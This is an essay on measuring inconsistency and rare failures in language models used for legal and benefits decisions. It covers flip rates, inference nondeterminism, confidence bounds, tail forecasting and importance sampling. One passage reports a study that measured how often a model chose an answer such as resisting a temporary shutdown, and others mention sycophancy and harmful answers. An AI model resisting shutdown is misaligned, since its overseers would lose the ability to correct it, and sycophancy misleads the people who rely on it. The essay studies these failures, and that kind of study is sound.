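# Reliability Standards for Language Models in Legal and Other High-Stakes Decisions

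## What an inconsistent answer is and what it proves

A large language model is a computer program that extends a given text one fragment at a time. Lawyers use these models for research and drafting, vendors build legal products on them, and some scholars have proposed using them to help judges decide cases. People usually evaluate such models by accuracy, the share of answers that match a known correct answer. In legal decisions, the correct answer is often unknown. Nobody can check a prediction that a suspect would reoffend if released once the court has jailed him, and competent judges disagree about hard cases. Consistency testing doesn't require a known correct answer because it compares a model's answers with each other.

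Take an invented benefits claim. A warehouse worker resigns after her employer cuts her week from 38 hours to 20, and she applies for unemployment benefit. The rule bars anyone who left a job without good cause. An official pastes the file into a model, asks whether to grant or refuse, and gets "refuse". Then:

- The official submits the identical file again and gets "grant". This is run-to-run instability: different answers to the identical text on separate runs.
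- A colleague types up the same facts in her own words, with "quit" for "resigned" and the hours before the dates, and gets "grant". This is paraphrase inconsistency: different answers to wordings that have the same meaning.
- Someone adds a fact that the file had left out. A week before the worker resigned, the employer offered to restore her full hours. That can only hurt her claim, yet the answer moves from "refuse" to "grant". This is logical inconsistency: answers to related questions that cannot all be right.

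A flip is a change in the model's decision between two inputs that should receive the same one. The repeated file and the reworded file each produced a flip. The added offer fits this definition less strictly, because changing from "grant" to "refuse" once the offer came to light would be sensible, and only a change from "refuse" to "grant" could not be justified.

A flip rate can count cases or comparisons between runs, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose a tester runs 100 files 20 times each. Ten files split 19 to 1, and the other ninety never change. By cases, the flip rate is 10%. Each file has 190 possible pairs of runs, and 19 of those pairs disagree in each split file. That makes 190 disagreements in 19,000 pairs, so the flip rate by comparisons is 1%. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would presumably prefer to report the lower one.

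### The general form of a consistency check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wrote down the logic that these examples share. A tester picks a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever the inputs stand in relation P, the correct answers must stand in relation Q. With inputs x₁, x₂, … and correct answers y₁, y₂, …:

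P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The tester then looks for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's answers break Q. For the reworded file, P is "same meaning" and Q is "same decision". For the added offer, P is "the second file differs only by a damaging fact" and Q is "if the first decision is to refuse, so is the second". The same form applies to probabilities. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing.

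Q holds among the correct answers, so if all of the model's answers were correct, Q would hold among them. Q fails, so at least one answer is wrong.

We can tell that at least one of the model's answers is wrong without knowing the correct answers, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one. If the worker deserved refusal on both versions of her file, the "grant" is wrong. If she deserved the benefit on both, the "refuse" is wrong. If she deserved it only on the version that didn't mention the offer, both answers are wrong.

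The proof rests on two premises, and in law people can dispute both. The first is that the inputs stand in relation P. "Quit" and "resigned" seem interchangeable, but a reader might take "quit" to mean that the employee stormed out and "resigned" to mean that they gave written notice, in which case the two files describe different events. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still conceded that they may have missed some unsound ones.

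The other premise is that a correct answer exists. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions to three models, each question distilled from a federal appeal on which the judges had split two to one. A legal expert read pairs of outputs in which the same model had favoured opposite parties on the same text. The expert found none of the analyses unsound; they differed in how much weight they gave the competing arguments. A defender of the model could therefore argue that a reasonable court could have reached either outcome, and that the inconsistency doesn't prove an error.

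That reply seems fair, but it still leaves the litigant with a decision based on nothing in her file. Virginia's Supreme Court permanently removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a custody question by tossing a coin, and presumably both parents had arguable claims there too. The reply is also much weaker when applied to the added offer. People can draw the line for "good cause" in many places, but no line would give the worker good cause only once she has turned down her old hours.

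### How much error a disagreement rate implies

For yes/no decisions the argument yields a number. Take many pairs of equivalent inputs, and let d be the share of pairs on which the model's two answers disagree. In a disagreeing pair exactly one answer is wrong. In an agreeing pair the answers are both right or both wrong; let b be the share of all pairs in which both are wrong. Each pair holds two answers, so:

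average error rate = (d + 2b) / 2 = d/2 + b

Since b cannot be negative, the average error rate is at least d/2. If a tester submits 1,000 claims in two wordings each and 40 pairs disagree, at least 40 of the 2,000 answers, or 2%, are wrong. The same minimum applies to the added-fact check, because each violating pair also contains at least one wrong answer.

"Average" here means the average over both wordings. In the example, the model might be right on every original file and wrong on 40 of the paraphrases, which gives error rates of 0% and 4%. So a flip rate measured with odd-sounding paraphrases doesn't necessarily imply any error on files as people write them. Repeated runs of identical text don't have this problem, because neither run is more natural than the other.

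A low disagreement rate does not show that a model's error rate is low. In the same 1,000 pairs, the model could also have given the same wrong answer twice in 300 pairs. It would then have given 640 wrong answers out of 2,000, or 32%, while the disagreement rate stayed at 4%. A model that outputs "refuse" for every claim has a disagreement rate of zero, but if 600 of the 1,000 claimants deserve the benefit, it is wrong 60% of the time. In general, a disagreement rate of d allows any average error rate from d/2 to 1 − d/2. At d = 0 that range runs from 0% to 100%, so perfect consistency alone gives no information about accuracy.

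The same problem arises with a single file. The per-case failure probability, p, is the chance that one run on a particular case gives the failure in question. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% whether p is 5% or 95%. A tester who sees only the disagreement therefore cannot tell a file that the model gets right 19 times in 20 from one that it gets wrong 19 times in 20.

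Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three models from 2024, running each question 20 times. Claude 3.5 was the most stable, with answers that varied on 10.6% of the questions. GPT-4o's answers varied on 43%, about four times as many, yet the two models agreed with the actual court about equally often (about 53% of the time for Claude 3.5 and 54% for GPT-4o). These figures are weak evidence of how good either model is at law, because the cases divided the judges themselves and a high score would be unlikely.

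### Why identical text can give different answers

At each step a language model computes a score for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). Suppose the next token decides the worker's claim, "grant" scores 2.0, "refuse" scores 1.0, and every other token has a negligible probability. The draw gives "grant" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so the output should be the same every time.

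In practice, a language model's scores for the same input often vary between runs. Computers store these scores with limited precision, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), argues that the order of addition changes between two runs of the same text mainly because of batching. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, and the order in which its arithmetic routines (kernels) add numbers depends on the size of the batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer to the worker's claim can depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service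 at that moment. A common theory was that the order changes because the many parallel cores of a graphics chip finish their work in unpredictable order. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives results identical to the last bit.

He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the model ran with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

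Rounding changes the chosen token only at a near tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's scores with a text processed alone and in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and every change fell among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. Running the same text alone twice changed nothing. Even a rate this low can matter in a legal analysis, which can run to thousands of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 benchmark study, found that in models which write out their reasoning before answering, a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. A near tie between other words could therefore affect whether the model later answers "grant".

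Engineers can remove this source of variation on servers they control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source serving system. Removing the variation makes inference slower. In He's demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the fixed-order kernels, and 42 after some optimisation.

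Customers of the large commercial models have less control. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any non-default temperature, and a setting of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a similar restriction for GPT-6 Astra, which also does not return the log probabilities that would show a tester how close two tokens were in probability. An agency that uses either model through these interfaces cannot set the temperature to 0, so it has to run the same prompt repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary.

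Many legal products look up statutes and cases before the model answers, so the official may type the same question twice while the model receives two different texts. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, does not stop a live database, the retrieved documents or the model version from changing. To isolate run-to-run instability, a tester has to record and replay everything that reached the model.

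Even full determinism would only partly fix inconsistency. A fixed-order server would give the worker the same answer to the same question every time, but the model might still rate two answers almost equally, and rewording the question can then change which one it gives. When Fluri and colleagues repeatedly asked OpenAI's 2023 models identical forecasting questions, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong disagreements between paraphrases.

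### Who chooses the input

A model's flip rate also depends on who picks the inputs and whether that person sees the model's answers while picking them. Ordinary inputs are cases as they arrive in normal use. Natural rewordings come from people who restate a case for their own reasons, such as a caseworker summarising an interview or an interpreter translating a statement. Deliberate search, or adversarial search, means choosing or optimising inputs to find failures, typically by trying many variants and keeping the ones that change the answer. The difference in flip rate can be large even on the same model and cases. Fluri and colleagues found far more flips in a legal classifier when they reworded the fact that carried the most weight than when they reworded a fact at random.

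All of this can occur within one legal caseload, because the parties write much of what the decision-maker reads. The warehouse worker fills in her own form and does not know that a model will process it. A volunteer at an advice centre might restate her account more tidily. The employer's lawyer, who contests hundreds of such claims a year, could run ten drafts of the objection through the same commercial model and file whichever one gets the answer "refuse". Each draft might be truthful, and choosing words for their effect on the reader is a normal part of an advocate's work. An agency that tests its model only on forms like the worker's will not learn how it responds to drafts selected in this way.

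Advocacy also makes flips harder to count. A better argument should sometimes change the outcome, so different decisions on two briefs count as a flip only if the briefs present the same facts and arguments in different words. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme avoided this problem by having another model, OpenAI's o1, write each question and instructing it to present both sides' best arguments at equal strength. Their instability rates therefore describe repeated runs on a balanced summary, which is an easier test than a file that one side's lawyer has polished.

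## What a test with few or no failures can establish

Suppose the benefits agency draws 3,000 past claims at random, has clerks reword each one, and submits both versions to the model. The model gives matching decisions on all 3,000 pairs. The flip rate by cases is zero in this test, but the model may still flip on other claims. A model that flips on one claim in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of showing no flips in a random sample of 3,000.

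### The rule of three

Let p be the share of all the agency's claims on which the model would flip. A randomly drawn claim avoids a flip with probability 1 − p, so n independent claims all avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. After a clean test, the 95% bound is the value of p that would make a clean test only 5% likely:

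(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 claims, the bound is 0.1%.

The 95% means that if the true flip rate were 0.1% or higher, at most one such test in twenty would find no flips. That is different from a 95% probability that this model flips on fewer than 0.1% of claims, which would also depend on how good the model seemed before the test.

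If one flip turns up, the tester looks for the p that makes "no more than one flip" 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If a test of n claims finds one flip, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 4.74/n. If it finds two, the bound is about 6.30/n. On 3,000 claims, these bounds are 0.16% and 0.21%. To support a bound of 0.1%, the agency needs to test about 4,740 claims to allow for one flip, or 6,300 to allow for two.

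An agency has to choose the number of test claims before it starts. If it finds one flip in 3,000 claims and then adds 1,740 more, hoping not to see a second, it gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true flip rate of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Repairing the model after a flip is a bigger problem, because the earlier clean results came from a different model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

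A strict test also rejects good models. If the true flip rate is 0.05%, half the rate the agency will accept, the model gets through 3,000 claims without a flip only 22% of the time. If the test uses 6,300 claims and allows two flips, the model passes 39% of the time. A vendor who wants a 90% chance of passing the 3,000-claim test needs a model that flips on about one claim in 28,000.

### Cases and runs

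In all these formulas, n is the number of cases. If the agency had taken 100 claims and reworded each one 30 times, it would also have 3,000 comparisons. But thirty rewordings of a hopeless claim would probably all be refused, and they would add little to what the first one showed. In the worst case, the agency learns no more than it would from one comparison per claim, so its bound is 3%.

Repeated runs measure how stable the model is on one particular file. Suppose the model must answer "grant" or "refuse" and gives the less common answer with probability p. Twenty runs all agree with probability (1 − p)²⁰ + p²⁰, so the chance that they expose the instability is:

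1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − p²⁰

If a model gives a minority answer on 10% of runs, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of showing that answer at least once. The chance falls to 18% if the model gives the answer on 1% of runs, and to 2% if it does so on 0.1%. A tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 1% of the time. The questions that looked stable in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 20-run study may therefore include some on which the model gives the opposite answer one time in ten.

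We cannot learn how the model treats one file by running it on another, however many times we do so. A million runs of the warehouse worker's claim would measure her chance of a "grant" very precisely, but the next claimant's chance could still be anything.

With a budget of 20,000 runs, the agency could test 10,000 claims twice each or 1,000 claims twenty times each. Testing more claims gives a better estimate of how often, across the caseload, the model gives different answers to the same claim. Running each claim more times better identifies which claims are unstable. Very different models can have the same average error rate. One might give the wrong answer every time on one claim in 1,000, while another might have a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer on every claim. Both are wrong 0.1% of the time, but under the first model the same people lose however often they reapply. If the agency knows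 the correct answers, it can tell the two models apart by rerunning the claims that failed.

### Small rates at large scale

A model that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail about 100 times in a million. The upper bound from the 3,000-claim test is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

The expected number of failures differs from the chance of seeing at least one. In n independent uses, each with probability p of failure, the expected number is np and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million uses a day, failures average one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two quantities as equal in a footnote, which is a good approximation only when the expected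 number is far below one.

### Forecasting the worst cases

When no case fails, a pass/fail test records the same result for every case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same cases by measuring each one's probability of failure. This can be done by running a case many times or, where the model's token probabilities are available, by calculating the chance of a particular output directly. In 1,000 cases that all passed, most might have a failure probability near zero, ten might be above 0.1%, and one might be at 1%. The way these highest probabilities increase gives some indication of what a larger set would contain.

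To extrapolate, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score keeps the cases in the same order but spreads them over the whole number line. A failure probability of 0.1% scores −1.93, 1% scores −1.53 and 50% scores 0.37.

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, in which the share of cases above a high score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. If S(ψ) is the share of cases that score above ψ, then for high scores:

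ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

This is a straight line, and they fit it to the ten highest-scoring test cases. Now let Q(n) be the score that only one case in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so:

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The last equation in the paper's derivation has ln n − b in the bracket, which does not follow from the previous line. We convert the score Q back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

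Suppose that in a test of 1,000 claims, one claim in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1%. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. Extending the line gives a predicted failure probability above 4.6% for one claim in 10,000 and above 13% for one in 100,000. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give a one-in-100 threshold of 97% instead of the 0.1% used to fit the line.

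Jones and colleagues tried the method on machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% came that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

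Another of their experiments is closer to a decision to grant or refuse. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers under about 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's text. One answer to each question was undesirable, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability past 50%, which is when an agency would most want a forecast. Their forecasts of the share of prompts that would push it past 50% were typically off by a factor of about eleven. An agency could use such a forecast as a warning that reversals will appear at scale, but could hardly use it to estimate how many there will be.

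The method assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the line stays straight beyond the last tested case. With only ten points, a different sample of test cases can produce a noticeably different line, and the published method gives no margin of error for its forecasts.

### Measuring a rare failure in one case

Measuring a failure probability of one in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of runs on a single case. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They draw outputs from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, and then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. With k outputs x₁, …, xₖ, the estimate is:

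p̂ = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × M(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise, M(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x in this case, and A(x) is the probability that the altered copy does. Suppose the original fails with probability 0.01% and the copy with probability 20%. Of 500 outputs from the copy, about 100 will be failures. If M(x)/A(x) is the same for all of them, each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.01%, which matches the original's failure rate. Running the original model 500 times would produce no failures 95% of the time.

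The estimate is right on average if the copy can produce every output the original can. It becomes erratic if the copy behaves too differently from the original, because a few outputs carry very large weights. Angell and colleagues make the copy by activation steering. They compare the model's internal activity on examples that do and don't show the failure, and use the difference to push its processing towards failure. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

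The researchers tested their importance sampling method on hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, they asked two small open models 20 leading questions. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Llama-3.1-8B replied in one run that it could find no such information, but in another it gave a Latin name and a habitat. Measured against 10,000 ordinary runs per question, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer failure. Across the experiments, it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

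They also compared testing a model once with testing it many times. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An agency that uses a model at temperature 1 therefore can't rely on a test at temperature 0.

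Some of that gap may come from grading errors. Another model judged whether each output was harmful, and a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Grading errors are less of a worry when the output is just "grant" or "refuse", which a simple program can read.

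A precise estimate of the failure probability for one text may not hold when the text is reworded. When a different model reworded each request 25 times, the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from about 0.02% to 45% in the worst rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 is a mild form of deliberate search, so a typical rewording presumably changes the probability less.

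Angell and colleagues move from individual cases to a caseload using F, the share of tested cases whose failure probability is at or below some threshold. The chance that n new cases include at least one above the threshold is then 1 − Fⁿ. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict this chance for the other 70%, and the prediction was close. However, they seem to have split the rewordings at random, in which case nearly every "unseen" request closely resembled one in the 30%, and a new claimant's file would be a harder test of the method.

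The method also requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it. An agency that rents a commercial model can't make the altered copy itself, so it would have to ask the vendor for the estimates.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to confirm the failure rates expected of aircraft flight-control software. The expected wait for a single failure was over a million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

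They also considered the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, fitting a curve to the falling failure rate, and extending the curve. For one program, they had data on six bugs but would have had to remove 23 before the curve reached the required rate. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. They saw little reason to trust a curve at extremely low failure rates just because it had worked at moderate ones.

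That objection applies to the straight-line forecast too. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. They suggest that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on the same plot. Butler and Finelli would presumably reply that nobody can check the forecast at that scale without running billions of queries. The straight line seems a reasonable basis for planning a test or deciding what to investigate further, but a poor one for certifying a model at a failure rate nobody has observed.

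Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a period without failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time t₀ should give it this chance of surviving a further time t:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of running another t₀ hours without one is one half. Likewise, 3,000 claims without a flip give only even odds that the next 3,000 will also be free of flips. Being 95% sure about the next 1,000 would take 19,000 claims without a flip. Littlewood and Strigini argued that better statistics can't close this gap, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

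Strong prior confidence could close the gap between what the test shows and what the standard requires, but that confidence also needs evidence. A vendor might point out that its last five releases all met the standard. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which a development method that has succeeded in all n of its attempts has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next one. For five releases that is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the new release falls short, even if it is the same kind of product as the earlier ones.

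Testing is more promising for legal decisions than for flight control because the inputs arrive more slowly, a difference whose importance Butler and Finelli recognized. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up within hours. They calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. At one input a month, they shrink to 16 days. They doubted that many real systems would qualify, partly because someone also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. But a benefits agency receives its inputs slowly, and a consistency test needs no answer key. If each pair of claims takes ten seconds and the agency runs 100 pairs at once, a million pairs take 28 hours. If no pair showed a flip, the upper bound would be about one flip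 in 330,000 claims.

The agency would probably run out of claims first. If it decides 20,000 a year, a million claims is fifty years of files, most of them decided under old rules. It could have a model write artificial claims, but it would have to show that they resemble real ones.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that with very long tests, doubt shifts to whether the testing software and the procedure for checking answers can be trusted. In the agency's test, for example, the software might discard replies that it can't read as "grant" or "refuse". A model may be especially likely to produce such replies in cases it handles badly, and discarding a few would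 be enough to make a failed test look free of failures.

### When future cases differ from the tested ones

The rule of three and the formula for surviving a further period both assume that future cases come from the same population as the test cases, though the rule of three makes no assumption about how failures are spread over the caseload. Angell and colleagues' estimate for a single case doesn't need the shared assumption because it applies only to that exact text, model and settings. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and said they knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

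We can still calculate how much a known change would weaken a result. Suppose employers' lawyers had drafted the objections in 150 of the agency's 3,000 test claims, and the model flipped on none of the 3,000. For those 150 claims alone, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/150, or 2%. If lawyers draft the objections in half of next year's claims, the test supports an overall bound of only about 1%, ten times the original 0.1%. An agency that expects one type of claim to become more common can test more claims of that type in advance.

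This calculation works only if next year's lawyer-drafted claims resemble the 150 in the test. They won't if the lawyers start choosing their drafts based on the model's answers. Jones and colleagues also exclude this situation from their method, noting that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

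## Experiments that repeat or reword the same question

Researchers measure how often a model contradicts itself by submitting the same question repeatedly, or rewording it, and comparing the answers. The share of cases in which they report that the answer changed ranges from about a tenth to nearly all. Much of that spread comes from which questions they chose, how many times they asked and what they accepted as a rewording.

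### Repeating questions that divided judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew their 500 questions from split decisions of the US Courts of Appeals, which sit one level below the Supreme Court. They dropped very short decisions, which tend to turn on procedure, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also dropped cases under state law, which differs from state to state. Each question has three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They changed the names so that a model would be less likely to recognise the case.

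The researchers ran each question 20 times at temperature 0. On each run, the model wrote an analysis and then, in response to a second prompt, named the party that should win. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers included at least one for each side. Gemini 1.5 was unstable on 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0%, and Claude 3.5 on 10.6%.

These percentages depend on the number of runs. If a model gives its less common answer to a question one time in ten, the question will usually count as unstable after 20 runs, but only 18% of the time after two. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had an unusually large number of questions on which almost all of the 20 answers agreed, so more runs would presumably raise their percentages. Claude 3.5's unstable questions did not cluster near full agreement.

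The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, compared with the 11 or 12 we would expect if their instabilities were independent. Their stability scores had correlations of 0.12 to 0.18, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. An agency therefore can't find the files on which one model is unstable by testing another. Question length didn't help predict instability either, except weakly for Gemini 1.5.

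One of the 24 questions concerned a restriction on commercial speech. Such a restriction is lawful only if it goes no further than necessary. On some runs the models found that the restriction met this test, and on others that it didn't. The phrase "no further than necessary" is loose enough to support either conclusion, and many legal standards are worded just as loosely.

Gemini 1.5 agreed with the actual court 46% of the time, compared with 53% and 54% for the other two models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reported all three figures as statistically different from chance, with a margin of error of about plus or minus one percentage point. That margin treats each model's 10,000 answers as independent, but each model answered 500 questions 20 times each. Since repeated answers to the same question mostly agree, the margin should be closer to four points, so none of the three models is clearly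 better or worse than a coin toss.

They also ran o1, the model that had written the questions, on 50 of them, at its fixed temperature of 1. It was unstable on 14 (28%), a lower rate than GPT-4o's despite the higher temperature. The paper reports a 96% probability that o1 is the more stable model, but this appears to misread a p-value of 4%, which is the chance of seeing a gap this large if the two models were equally stable. With only 50 questions, the result is little more than suggestive.

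All of these rates come from disputes on which experienced judges disagreed. These disputes suited the researchers' aim of testing hard questions, but most appeals don't produce a dissent, and most benefits claims are easier than most appeals.

### Rewording questions about ordinary meaning

American judges often read a disputed word in a statute or contract as an ordinary speaker of English would. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the parties disputed whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means. He reasoned that models can predict how people use words because they learn from text ranging from novels to gossip columns.

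Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea on 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a driver whose policy covers "accessories" claims for a satellite navigation unit damaged in his car. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss, using nine forms of the question. They read each answer from the probabilities of the first token the model would produce, so random sampling did not affect the results.

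With 15 models and 138 disputes there are 2,070 combinations. In only nine of them did all nine forms of the question get the same decision. The forms differed greatly in how often they pulled a model away from the answer it gave most often for that dispute:

| Form of the question | Answers that went against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
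| Is he not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

These shares come from the paper's counts for each form. Those counts add up to 5,974 answers against the majority, but the paper lists their total as 4,975.

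The models differed widely in consistency, which the overall figure of nine in 2,070 doesn't show. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15, gave the same decision on all nine forms for only five of the 138 disputes, but on at least seven of the nine for 125. A model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) split five to four on 129 disputes. A model that answered "yes" to every yes/no question and "A" to every multiple-choice question would split five to four every time, because "yes" means "covered" in four of the forms and "not covered" in three, and "A" means each of them once. The small model's record therefore looks more like answers given regardless of the question than like sensitivity to wording. On the plain yes/no form, three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

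The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. For each model and form, they measured how much of the variation in the human answers was explained by a straight-line fit to the model's probabilities. GPT-4 did best, at 60% on the plain yes/no form. Only one other model got above 50%, and only on its best form. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for answering "covered" every time.

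In one of GPT-4's misses, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

How bad 83% is depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study of decided court cases by Martínez, in which GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items. Martínez concluded that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. I think Martínez has a point about the comparison, but it applies only if the judge asks the question in the form that works best, and a judge can't know which form that is without data like those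 from Purushothama and colleagues.

### Whether more capable models are more repeatable

Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial training on text because they were testing the claim that a huge amount of text is enough. They report that a follow-up study by Petersen and colleagues used GPT-5 on similar disputes. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, though its answers still did not correlate well with people's. So sensitivity to simple rewordings may be shrinking.

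*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison across model generations, covering 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents, able to use tools such as a web browser or a database and take several steps towards a goal. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that require browsing, reading files and calculating. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent applies written rules on refunds and booking changes, and so is closer than GAIA to the work of a benefits office. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

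They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t, and T is the number of tasks, their outcome-consistency score is:

C = (1/T) × the sum of (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

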